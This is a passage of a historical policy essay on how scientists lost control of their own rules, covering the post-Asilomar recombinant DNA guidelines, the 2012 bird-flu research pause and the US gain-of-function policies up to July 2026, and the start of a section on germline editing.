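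Ullrich and his superiors lost a few weeks' work and no grants, but NIH could punish scientists when it chose to. It held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, an outspoken critic of the guidelines, for five months because a form was missing, although investigators found nothing unsafe in his laboratory. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He resigned as chair of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the report on his conduct to new grant applications.

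If scientists lose the ability to regulate themselves when an evasion first goes unpunished, biologists lost it on 4 February 1977, about two and a half years after the call for a moratorium. The breach was mild, since it began as a misunderstanding and tests soon showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used to replace it. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the earlier voluntary moratorium, though Baltimore mentioned one in the Soviet Union.

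It is also hard to say how far commerce caused the breach, because whoever won the race for insulin stood to gain both scientific fame and money. David Martin, a microbiologist at UCSF, blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". But Ullrich worked for a university laboratory, not for Genentech, and young scientists had competed for jobs and grants long before anyone offered them shares. A science writer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory found that among its younger members it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

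Genentech avoided the restrictions by using synthetic DNA. The guidelines were strictest about putting natural human DNA into bacteria, because a fragment taken from a human cell might carry unknown genes or a hidden virus. Using the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. But chemists knew insulin's amino acid sequence, so they could use the genetic code to work out a matching DNA sequence and build it from chemical components. A synthetic gene contained nothing unknown, and the guidelines did not restrict it in the same way. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital, near Los Angeles, to make the insulin gene.

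They first tested the method on somatostatin, a human hormone much smaller than insulin, and announced in December 1977 that bacteria had produced it. Genentech announced human insulin in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. Gilbert's group, which used natural DNA, had to work in a high-security laboratory in Britain. Riggs later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's method removed the hazard that the rules were meant to control, so the rules helped the company beat its rivals.

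### The Cambridge hearings

Governments took an interest before anyone had broken the guidelines. Harvard planned a laboratory for moderate-containment experiments, known as P3, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to stop it. The city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences, on 23 June and 7 July 1976, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" At the council's request, Harvard and MIT halted P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the question.

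The citizens' board worked for months, and the result surprised people who expected laymen to panic. On 7 February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and allowed the research to resume under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, the ordinance required safety training for workers and representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that reviewed experiments. Critics of Asilomar had complained that the people most exposed to any danger had no say. Scientists had not corrected this by the time the citizens of Cambridge did, within two years of the conference.

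A few other places followed. Berkeley, California, required private laboratories to obey the NIH guidelines, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. Scientists feared a confusing mixture of local restrictions, but local rules did little harm to business in Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, by the historian Robin Scheffler, argues that they enabled the biotechnology industry to grow there. *Beneath the biotech boom*, an MIT article about that research, explains that lenders and property developers would not pay for laboratories until they knew what the city would permit. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

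The council took over writing the rules for one city three days after Ullrich learned of his mistake. It accepted nearly everything scientists had already written, so biologists there lost their exclusive authority but kept most of their influence.

### The bills in Congress

By the spring of 1977 most people expected a federal law. On 7 March protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a National Academy of Sciences public forum, where speakers debated what the law would contain. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills over the next few years, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979.

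Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had his staff draft the first and most modest bill, which would have replaced local rules with temporary national ones. Members of Congress soon put forward more ambitious bills, and some seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because NIH could revise them quickly and scientists were more willing to accept them. His critics, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, replied that the agency paying for most of the research could not also regulate it.

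Scientists lobbied hard against the stronger bills. In June 1977, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids signed an open letter to Congress warning against restrictive laws. The 1973 session of this annual meeting had first asked the National Academy to consider the hazards. Cohen was also heavily involved in the campaign. He turned down a role in Genentech partly to protect his credibility, though he became an adviser to another firm, Cetus.

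Universities also had patents to consider. Latker, a government patent official, warned them in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that one bill would give the government all research plans in the field, including those for work without federal funding, and told them when they might be able to object. An inventor who has to reveal a plan too early can lose the right to a patent, so the letter is good evidence that commercial interests were involved alongside scientific ones by 1977, though it does not show how much difference the commercial interests made.

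None of the bills passed. Some members of Congress wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others thought the matter belonged to local government. The delay helped the scientists because new evidence about the hazards kept arriving while the members argued. The bills failed even after *Science* had exposed the San Francisco breach and the Senate had held a hearing on it that November, and by mid-1978 the effort to pass a law was over. Such a scandal would probably have produced a law if legislators had still believed that an epidemic was likely.

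### The evidence and the relaxation

Most of the experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. The worst fear was that foreign DNA would make it cause an epidemic. British scientists had told the Asilomar conference that K-12 rarely passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to consider this.

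In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess whether K-12 carrying foreign DNA could cause an epidemic. To do so, a bacterium must survive in the gut, attach itself there, do damage and spread to other people, and each of these steps depends on several genes. K-12 had also become poorly adapted to life outside the laboratory. The participants concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen, and Fredrickson identifies this meeting as the point when that danger was dismissed as a serious hazard. The conclusion applied only to epidemics and to K-12, so it did not rule out harm to an individual laboratory worker or danger from other organisms.

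At about the same time, molecular biologists discovered another reason to worry less. Animal genes contain long interruptions, called introns, which animal cells remove before they make a protein. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to make an active protein in *E. coli* than people had assumed in 1975.

NIH also tested the danger directly. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. This was the most relevant experiment anyone had done, but it was published in March 1979, after NIH had loosened its rules.

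NIH announced that relaxation in December 1978, and it took effect the next month. It lowered the containment required for most K-12 experiments and moved much of the enforcement to universities. Further changes followed, and by the end of 1980, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest level of containment, and NIH no longer registered or reviewed about 97% of them.

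Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, whose department included NIH, refused to approve the 1978 revision until it gave the public a larger role. He reconstituted RAC, which had begun without any non-scientists and had only two by the end of 1976. By September 1980, nine members were molecular biologists or worked in related fields, seven came from other sciences, and eight worked in law, public policy, the environment or occupational health. Biologists could no longer outvote the other members, though they could still persuade them. Fredrickson accepted the change reluctantly, but later decided that the new members had calmed the controversy.

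### Voluntary rules for companies

RAC's new members soon asked whether companies should have to follow the guidelines. In May 1979 the committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to make the guidelines compulsory for everyone. Califano chose a voluntary scheme instead, which NIH added to the guidelines in January 1980.

A company that joined the scheme set up a safety committee like a university's and registered its projects with NIH. It could first ask officials whether they would have to release its documents to the public, and withdraw them if so. To grow more than ten liters of culture, which manufacturing required, it applied to RAC and described the DNA it planned to use. RAC considered these applications in private to protect trade secrets. Some members objected to the secrecy and stayed away.

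Companies had sound reasons to take part. If an engineered organism hurt someone, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Congress might still pass a law if companies behaved badly. Most of the precautions resembled steps drug makers already took to keep their products pure. The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the rules, but this is weak reassurance, since NIH inspected very little and could impose no penalty. RAC did not have an expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began to review factory-scale work. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because RAC gave its approval without any power to enforce its rules.

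The National Library of Medicine says federal agencies compelled private laboratories to obey the guidelines, but the 1981 account, which is closer to the events, explains in detail why nobody could.

NIH had never wanted to be a regulator, and it saw RAC's work with companies as temporary. The White House ended the arrangement in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration became responsible for foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture for crops and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and many of the microbes that companies wanted to release outdoors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration covered worker safety, and NIH kept its guidelines for laboratory research. By early 1990, Fredrickson reports, the EPA was refusing to attend meetings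 of the committee that was supposed to coordinate the agencies.

The framework came too late to have ended the scientists' control. It gave regulators authority over products, which the scientists had never had much power to govern.

### Two explanations of the relaxation

Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994), a history of genetic engineering policy, connects the changes in the rules to molecular biologists' growing business interests. Yi similarly argues that efforts to increase the rewards of commercial work contributed to the relaxation of the rules. He thinks that by the late 1970s scientists worried less about safety than about how the rules and patents affected competition. There was competitive pressure from abroad. The Office of Technology Assessment heard that two European groups had gained about a year's start on the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited copying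 its DNA.

Berg, Fredrickson and others emphasize that the feared hazards never appeared. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on RAC, gives a careful version of this view in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks that the initial caution was reasonable and delayed research by two or three years at most. He also thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they lacked a clear procedure for revising them. Maxine Singer, a government scientist with no part in the insulin race, had helped to raise the alarm. By the start of 1979 she was complaining that RAC had become "ponderous" and was relaxing the rules too slowly.

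NIH announced the first relaxation of the rules in 1978, so later events that encouraged investment in biotechnology can't have caused it. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* on 16 June 1980 that an inventor could patent a living microbe made by humans. The Bayh-Dole Act, which encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with federal money, passed later that year. Wright's own chapter titles date the "cloning gold rush" to 1979–1982, also after the first relaxation.

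The dates don't settle the main disagreement. The insulin race began, the Falmouth specialists met and the bills collapsed before NIH changed its rules in December 1978, so any of these could have contributed. Walters notes that several industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same time. This could have happened because they were all reading the same evidence or because each was afraid of falling behind the others.

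Commercial pressure was probably not the main reason NIH relaxed the rules, because it kept the limits that companies disliked most. NIH relaxed the rules first and furthest for K-12, the organism about which scientists had the most reassuring evidence. It kept the ten-liter limit and required separate approval each time a company increased the scale of its work, which many people in industry thought unnecessary. It also continued to forbid the release of engineered organisms without permission. Genentech had less to gain from weaker rules than the commercial explanation suggests, because it had made insulin under the strict ones and the relaxation mainly helped rivals who used natural DNA.

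The evidence about hazards therefore seems to explain what NIH changed better than competition does, though competition may well explain some of the speed. Scientists who wanted to get on with their work had a strong incentive to find the evidence convincing. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organizers supported proposals to abolish RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary, but NIH kept RAC and the mandatory rules.

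### Whether control was lost or no longer needed

The strict containment of K-12 experiments was no longer needed by the end of 1978. Researchers and officials relaxed it openly through RAC, the committee that scientists had asked for in 1974, and no epidemic followed. Walters judged that RAC had essentially finished the job the Asilomar conference gave it by about 1982.

But biologists had lost their exclusive authority before the evidence persuaded most officials that it was safe to relax the rules. Cambridge passed its ordinance four months before the Falmouth meeting. Califano insisted on a broader committee while scientists were asking for more freedom, because he did not think good evidence was enough reason to leave the decision to them alone. Officials and citizens wanted a say in who accepted the risk, a question that data on *E. coli* could not settle.

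Biologists also never gained control over companies, and that lack of control would have mattered a great deal if the hazards had been real. If a dangerous organism had emerged in 1980, NIH could have cut off a university's grants within days but could only have asked a company to stop.

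## Why did the flu researchers' pause give way to government rules?

Influenza researchers paused their most disputed experiments in January 2012 and ended the pause a year later without agreeing on rules to replace it. The US government wrote the rules instead. In February 2013 it began requiring officials to review certain proposals for work on one strain of bird flu before funding them. By July 2026 it had barred federal money for a much wider range of experiments, on pathogens of any kind. Laboratory accidents, fear of deliberate misuse and the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 contributed to these rules at different times.

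### Two studies of bird flu

In 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was devastating bird populations. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from direct contact with birds. It did not pass from person to person, but scientists and health officials feared it might mutate into a form that did. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use as a model for flu in people.

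The results suggested that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic, which gave governments a reason to prepare. But the altered viruses might escape from a laboratory, and a full published account might help someone else make them. The viruses' spread among ferrets did not prove that either would spread among people, and no ethical experiment could settle the question.

Fouchier's own descriptions added to the alarm. He told an influenza conference in September 2011 that a "stupid" experiment had produced an airborne strain and that this was "very bad news". He also called the strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) recounts that the press seized on the story, and that it soon emerged he had sent *Science* a paper containing the details.

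The US health department had funded both projects. NIH had chosen Fouchier's department for a research network supporting the national pandemic flu plan, and the terms required foreign grantees to follow NIH policies. But the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic virus. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse, had recommended a review process for such work, but officials had not set one up by the time the two manuscripts reached the journals.

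### The argument over publication

Late in 2011 officials asked the NSABB to review the manuscripts, which the teams had submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The board had no legal power over either journal. In December it recommended that the journals publish the papers without "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research". Its chair said the likely harm from full publication outweighed the benefit, but that people with a legitimate need should still have access to the details. The researchers and editors agreed on condition that governments made progress on policy. The editors also wanted to know how the US government would share the withheld details.

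Other scientists thought that withholding anything would slow preparations for a pandemic. Withholding research might also have damaged a new World Health Organization (WHO) agreement under which countries share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva agreed by consensus that the research was essential, that the journals should publish it in full, and that restricting access was impractical.

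The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions. In March 2012 the board voted unanimously to recommend full publication of one paper and by twelve to six to recommend it for the other. Murdock and Koepsell list several influences on the board's reversal of its December position, including clarifications from the researchers, unpublished data discussed in Geneva, classified security information and a new US policy on research that could be misused.

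Publication was a late stage to impose limits, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had announced his result months earlier. It was also when a government first used legal power. The Dutch authorities wanted Fouchier to get an export license for his manuscript, which delayed its publication.

### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, while the NSABB's first recommendation still stood, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed to stop any work on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses "more transmissible in mammals", and not to experiment with live viruses that had already passed between ferrets. In the same statement they defended their research as safe and important. They wanted time to explain it to the public, discuss it at an international meeting and let governments consider what to do.

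The researchers extended the pause well beyond 60 days. Three leading flu researchers later called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. Murdock and Koepsell attribute part of the delay to scientists with NIH grants, who were waiting for the agency to settle its funding rules. In December 2012 NIH held a workshop at which flu researchers from several countries commented on its draft. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over, and on 21 February the US government published its rules. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that a second document, released the same day, covered a broader list of pathogens and toxins.

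Like the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, the flu researchers' pause was voluntary, narrow and temporary, but it came later in the research. In 1974, biologists asked colleagues to postpone work that most of them had not begun. The flu researchers stopped after producing the results that had caused the alarm, so their pause could prevent further experiments but could not remove the viruses or the knowledge of how to make them.

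The scientists who called for the flu pause were also less persuasive judges of the risk than the 1974 signatories, who had raised the alarm themselves when few outsiders had heard of recombinant DNA. By the time of the flu pause in 2012, other people had already raised the alarm, and the signatories included the two scientists under most criticism. The pause could therefore look like an attempt to wait out the criticism, even if the researchers sincerely wanted a debate.

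The larger difference was that the flu researchers never wrote an equivalent of the Asilomar statement for NIH to adopt. By December 2012, they were commenting on text that NIH was writing.

By the test this history applies to every technology, the flu researchers' window for setting their own norms closed in January 2013, when they ended the pause, their only collective rule, without replacing it. The pause had lasted a year, and neither Epstein nor Murdock and Koepsell record a breach. In March 2012 the government had issued a policy on research open to misuse, covering 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. That could support an earlier date, but the policy left the pause in force and mainly told agencies to review the projects they funded. It is also arguable that the window barely opened, since the researchers spent much of the year waiting for NIH.

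### The first government rules

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, issued the February 2013 framework. It applied to proposals likely to produce H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air among mammals. Officials above the funding agency had to confirm that each proposal met seven conditions. The agency could not fund a proposal without their approval, but approval did not oblige it to do so.

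Epstein considers the first condition, that the virus could arise through natural evolution, the most important. He calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and reasons that research on a virus that would never arise naturally has little benefit, because the only likely source of an outbreak is the research itself. The other conditions required an important public health question, no safer way to answer it, adequate protection against accidents and against theft or misuse, results that scientists could share widely, and funding that allowed proper oversight. In August 2013 HHS extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China.

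All the later US policies up to 2024 followed the same pattern. They defined the work that needed special review, set conditions for it and required someone above the funding agency to check those conditions. They applied only to government-funded research. After the new rules came in, Fouchier said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued his studies with European Union funding.

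| Date | Measure | Written by | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Voluntary pause | 39 flu researchers | Stops work that makes H5N1 spread more easily among mammals |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | HHS | Requires high-level review before funding |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | White House | Stops federal money for selected work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | HHS | Replaces the pause with case-by-case review |
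| May 2024 | Policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | White House | Requires special review for more studies |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | President Trump | Suspends "dangerous" gain-of-function research and orders a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | White House | Bans federal money for seven classes of outcome |

### The split of 2014

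In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus that someone should have destroyed or moved decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. Nobody involved had been trying to build a pandemic virus, but if such mistakes could happen in government laboratories with long experience of dangerous organisms, they could also happen in a laboratory that was trying to build one.

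Scientists disagreed publicly about what followed from this. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". It also argued that nobody could weigh the risks against the benefits accurately, because the results of such research are often unexpected.

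That last argument supports either side. If researchers cannot predict what an experiment will yield, a reviewer may be giving up an unforeseen benefit by refusing it or accepting an unforeseen danger by allowing it. The disagreement was about who should bear the burden of proof, and flu researchers had no agreed way to settle it. The critics could not stop the experiments by argument alone, and the researchers' promises to be careful were not enough to reassure them.

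On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Epstein attributes this decision to the accidents. The funding halt was to last until the government had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, which was close to what the Cambridge Working Group had asked for. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

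The review took more than two years. The National Academies held two international meetings, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific delivered an analysis of risks and benefits in April 2016, and the NSABB issued recommendations in May. The White House published guidance for departments in January 2017, and HHS adopted its own framework that December. Officials made the decisions, with scientists advising them at every stage.

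### COVID-19 and the 2024 policy

The pandemic turned a specialist dispute into a political one. Some people suspected that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, perhaps after researchers altered it, while others thought the evidence pointed to wild or farmed animals. US-funded researchers in Wuhan, where the outbreak began, had altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The pandemic and concern about those studies both led to the new policy of May 2024, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

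COVID-19 also exposed a scientific weakness in the existing rules. In 2022 the NSABB proposed that special review no longer depend on a pathogen having a high fatality rate. COVID-19 kills a small proportion of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it caused enormous harm, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in *The New York Times*. In December 2022 Congress passed a law on pandemic preparedness, which the White House later cited as part of the authority for its policy.

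The 2024 policy combined several earlier ones and required special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, had been pressing for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he gave the policy an A minus. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would get little detailed information about the risky projects. Epstein criticized the policy more fundamentally, for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. The policy required that benefits justify the risks, but without that principle it did not rule out building a pandemic pathogen that would otherwise probably never have existed.

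### The executive order of May 2025

The 2024 policy did not last long. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, but they took more than fourteen months.

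In the meantime agencies had to decide which projects to stop. On 18 June NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers how it would terminate or suspend work under the order, and the training company CITI Program warned them that they had until 30 June to check all their NIH-funded research. Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which oversees this field at NIH, listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and ordered a pause on every project on the original list, according to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The leaders argued that the order left the final decision to a process the White House would design. In this case government scientists could not even use their own judgment to apply the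 definition.

NIH eventually paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it likely to cause a dangerous epidemic. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, adds that some of the paused projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

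### What the policy of July 2026 bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. Earlier policies had required extra review for risky work, but this one prohibits federal funding for anything it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research. An experiment meets the definition if it could have serious consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

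- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life;
- weakening a useful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
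- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- re-creating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad. Research in other countries must meet American safety standards.

A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. An agency may fund it only after a new independent board has reviewed it. The board is to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and the government must publish its members' names. The board has 90 days to review a proposal where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. Its main task is to make sure a project stays outside the ban, so it cannot approve a prohibited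 experiment even if the expected benefits are large.

The two categories are hard to tell apart. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is forbidden, while one with a "non-trivial likelihood" of it can go to the board. The policy gives no probability for either phrase. It also says reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm to society, but does not explain how.

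Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it does not. If a project unexpectedly falls into one, the researchers must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Because the policy treats compliance as material to payment, an institution could also face a claim for defrauding the government over a false statement.

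The policy has much less control over privately funded research. A university that takes federal life sciences funding must check all its research in the field and report any privately funded work of these kinds once a year, but the ban covers only federal funding. The policy encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar procedures, and warns that refusing might affect their eligibility for it later. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law.

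Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a February 2025 Senate bill that would deny federal research grants to institutions doing certain gain-of-function work. Two others, introduced the next month, would create an independent board to approve funding for high-risk research.

### The wait for guidance

Most of the policy cannot operate until agencies explain how they will apply it. The text gives two deadlines for this, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. Counting from 20 July, these fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. The review board was due within 90 days. In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspension would end only when both the guidance and the board were in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes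 for its researchers, still showed the policy as a future change. The flagged projects were on hold, and there was no NIH guidance to follow.

In August, NIH also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar and are the oldest surviving product of scientific self-governance in this field. The new biosafety policy would cover all kinds of biohazards and, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), remove red tape for low-risk work. The public had until 19 October to respond, and NIH was still considering the draft a month later.

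### What drove the government

Officials were first concerned about misuse. They sent the manuscripts to the NSABB in 2011 because someone might use them to cause harm, and the general policy of March 2012 dealt with the same danger. In 2014 the main concern was accidents. The politics of COVID-19's origin could not have had any influence before 2020, and by then the government had been reviewing this research for seven years. The flu researchers had therefore lost control of the rules long before the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to it.

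The early interventions are weak evidence that the state was pursuing its own ends, because officials stepped in where scientists had asked for help or could not agree. The researchers had asked for time so that governments could consider solutions, and NIH invited them to comment on its draft. In 2014 some scientists wanted a halt and others opposed it, so any decision would have favored one group. The export license, which the Dutch government wanted while researchers were keeping to their pause, is better evidence of a separate state interest.

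The case is stronger for the years after 2020. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* introduced the 2025 cuts by noting that some people blamed such experiments for the pandemic. NIH's leaders were carrying out a presidential order rather than responding to a new accident when they restored projects that their own specialists had removed from the list. Under the 2026 policy, the director of national intelligence helps decide which foreign institutions are acceptable, so rivalry with other countries also plays a role.

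The government cites safety as its reason. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), the director of NIH says that this research can endanger American lives and national security, and that he promised at his confirmation hearing to strengthen oversight. He does not mention COVID-19. Safety and politics are hard to separate, because a voter who believes that an experiment caused the pandemic has a good reason to want such experiments stopped. The earlier reviews suggest that some oversight would have continued without COVID-19, but the suspicion that a laboratory caused the pandemic probably explains why the government moved from reviewing these experiments to banning them.

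### Why commerce played little part

Commercial interests had little to do with the flu experiments, the pause or the government rules that followed. Murdock and Koepsell point out that Fouchier held patents and had links with industry, and they presume from these ties that he was interested in future commercial uses. But they report nothing to suggest that a company paid for the experiments, broke the pause or lobbied to end it. A more transmissible flu virus is not a product. Knowledge gained from one might help someone design a vaccine, but that benefit is distant and uncertain, while an accident could be ruinous.

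The people who wanted to resume work believed that it would help the world prepare for a pandemic. They also stood to advance their careers by publishing important results in leading journals.

Public funding also let officials act without waiting for Congress, because NIH could change the rules for most American work in this field by changing the terms of its grants. Researchers who depend on one public agency are easier to organize, but that agency can also quickly replace the rules they set for themselves.

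### The virologists' case against the rules

Infectious disease researchers say the rules stop work that protects people. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying the new categories were so broad that shutting down the research in them would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, thought the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of banning research. He welcomed the attempt to bring foreign laboratories up to American standards.

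Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She points out that scientists do experiments because they don't know the result, so they can't always say beforehand whether one will fall under the policy. Since a university could lose its grants over a mistake, its lawyers may well advise against work that is probably legal. Her objection has some force, because the tuberculosis and antibody projects, which few people regard as a pandemic risk, have already been paused under a broad definition.

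Officials reply that the policy leaves most research alone. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and does not prohibit essential medical products. How closely the policy follows that intent in practice depends on the missing guidance.

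### The case for acting earlier

Other scientists think the government should have acted sooner and more precisely. Its own advisers asked for a review process in 2007, but the government revived the idea only in March 2012. Epstein judges that the 2012 policy would have caught the H5N1 research if it had existed when the teams proposed their work. Reviewers could then have suggested a safer method or refused funding before anyone made the viruses. Murdock and Koepsell similarly argue that NIH could have avoided part of the dispute by examining the proposed methods more closely, or by making Fouchier explain what those methods might produce. His institution had been considering research on how bird flu spreads since 1997, so the possibility did not surprise specialists.

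Supporters of firmer rules also object to letting an agency judge the risks of research that it wants to fund. SEJ (2024) noted that some researchers had called for an independent agency to make these decisions. The 2013 framework only partly addressed this objection, by moving the decision from NIH to its parent department. The board created in 2026 addresses it more fully, at least formally.

Even so, some people who wanted stricter rules are uneasy about the new ones. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, cautiously supported the 2025 order, but in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) he says officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall usually disagree about how much control this research needs, but both fear the policy's vague wording will stop experiments that carry almost no risk of disease.

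## Why did scientists' agreement on germline editing fail to bind everyone?

Scientists agreed in 2015 that nobody should yet use gene editing to make a baby, but they had no reliable way to enforce the agreement. NIH could enforce the recombinant DNA rules because it controlled grants, and that control later let officials replace the flu researchers' pause. Controlling grants was little use for germline editing, because Congress bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and many of the people able to do the work lived outside the United States. By April 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, had started a pregnancy with edited embryos. Dozens of people knew or suspected what he was doing, and nobody stopped him. A Chinese court imposed the heaviest punishment. His experiment led to three children, and no other births from edited embryos are publicly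 known.

### How editing an embryo differs from editing a patient

CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. A short piece of RNA guides a protein, usually Cas9, to a matching sequence, and the protein cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut. If it rejoins the ends, it often loses or adds a few DNA letters, which can disable the gene. If researchers supply a template, the cell may copy that instead. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first paper on CRISPR as a general editing tool in June 2012.

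Doctors already use the method on somatic cells, the body cells whose DNA a patient does not pass on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell anemia in 2023 (Zimmer, 2026). A mistake in such a treatment can harm the patient, who can agree to the risk, but the patient's children do not inherit the mistake.

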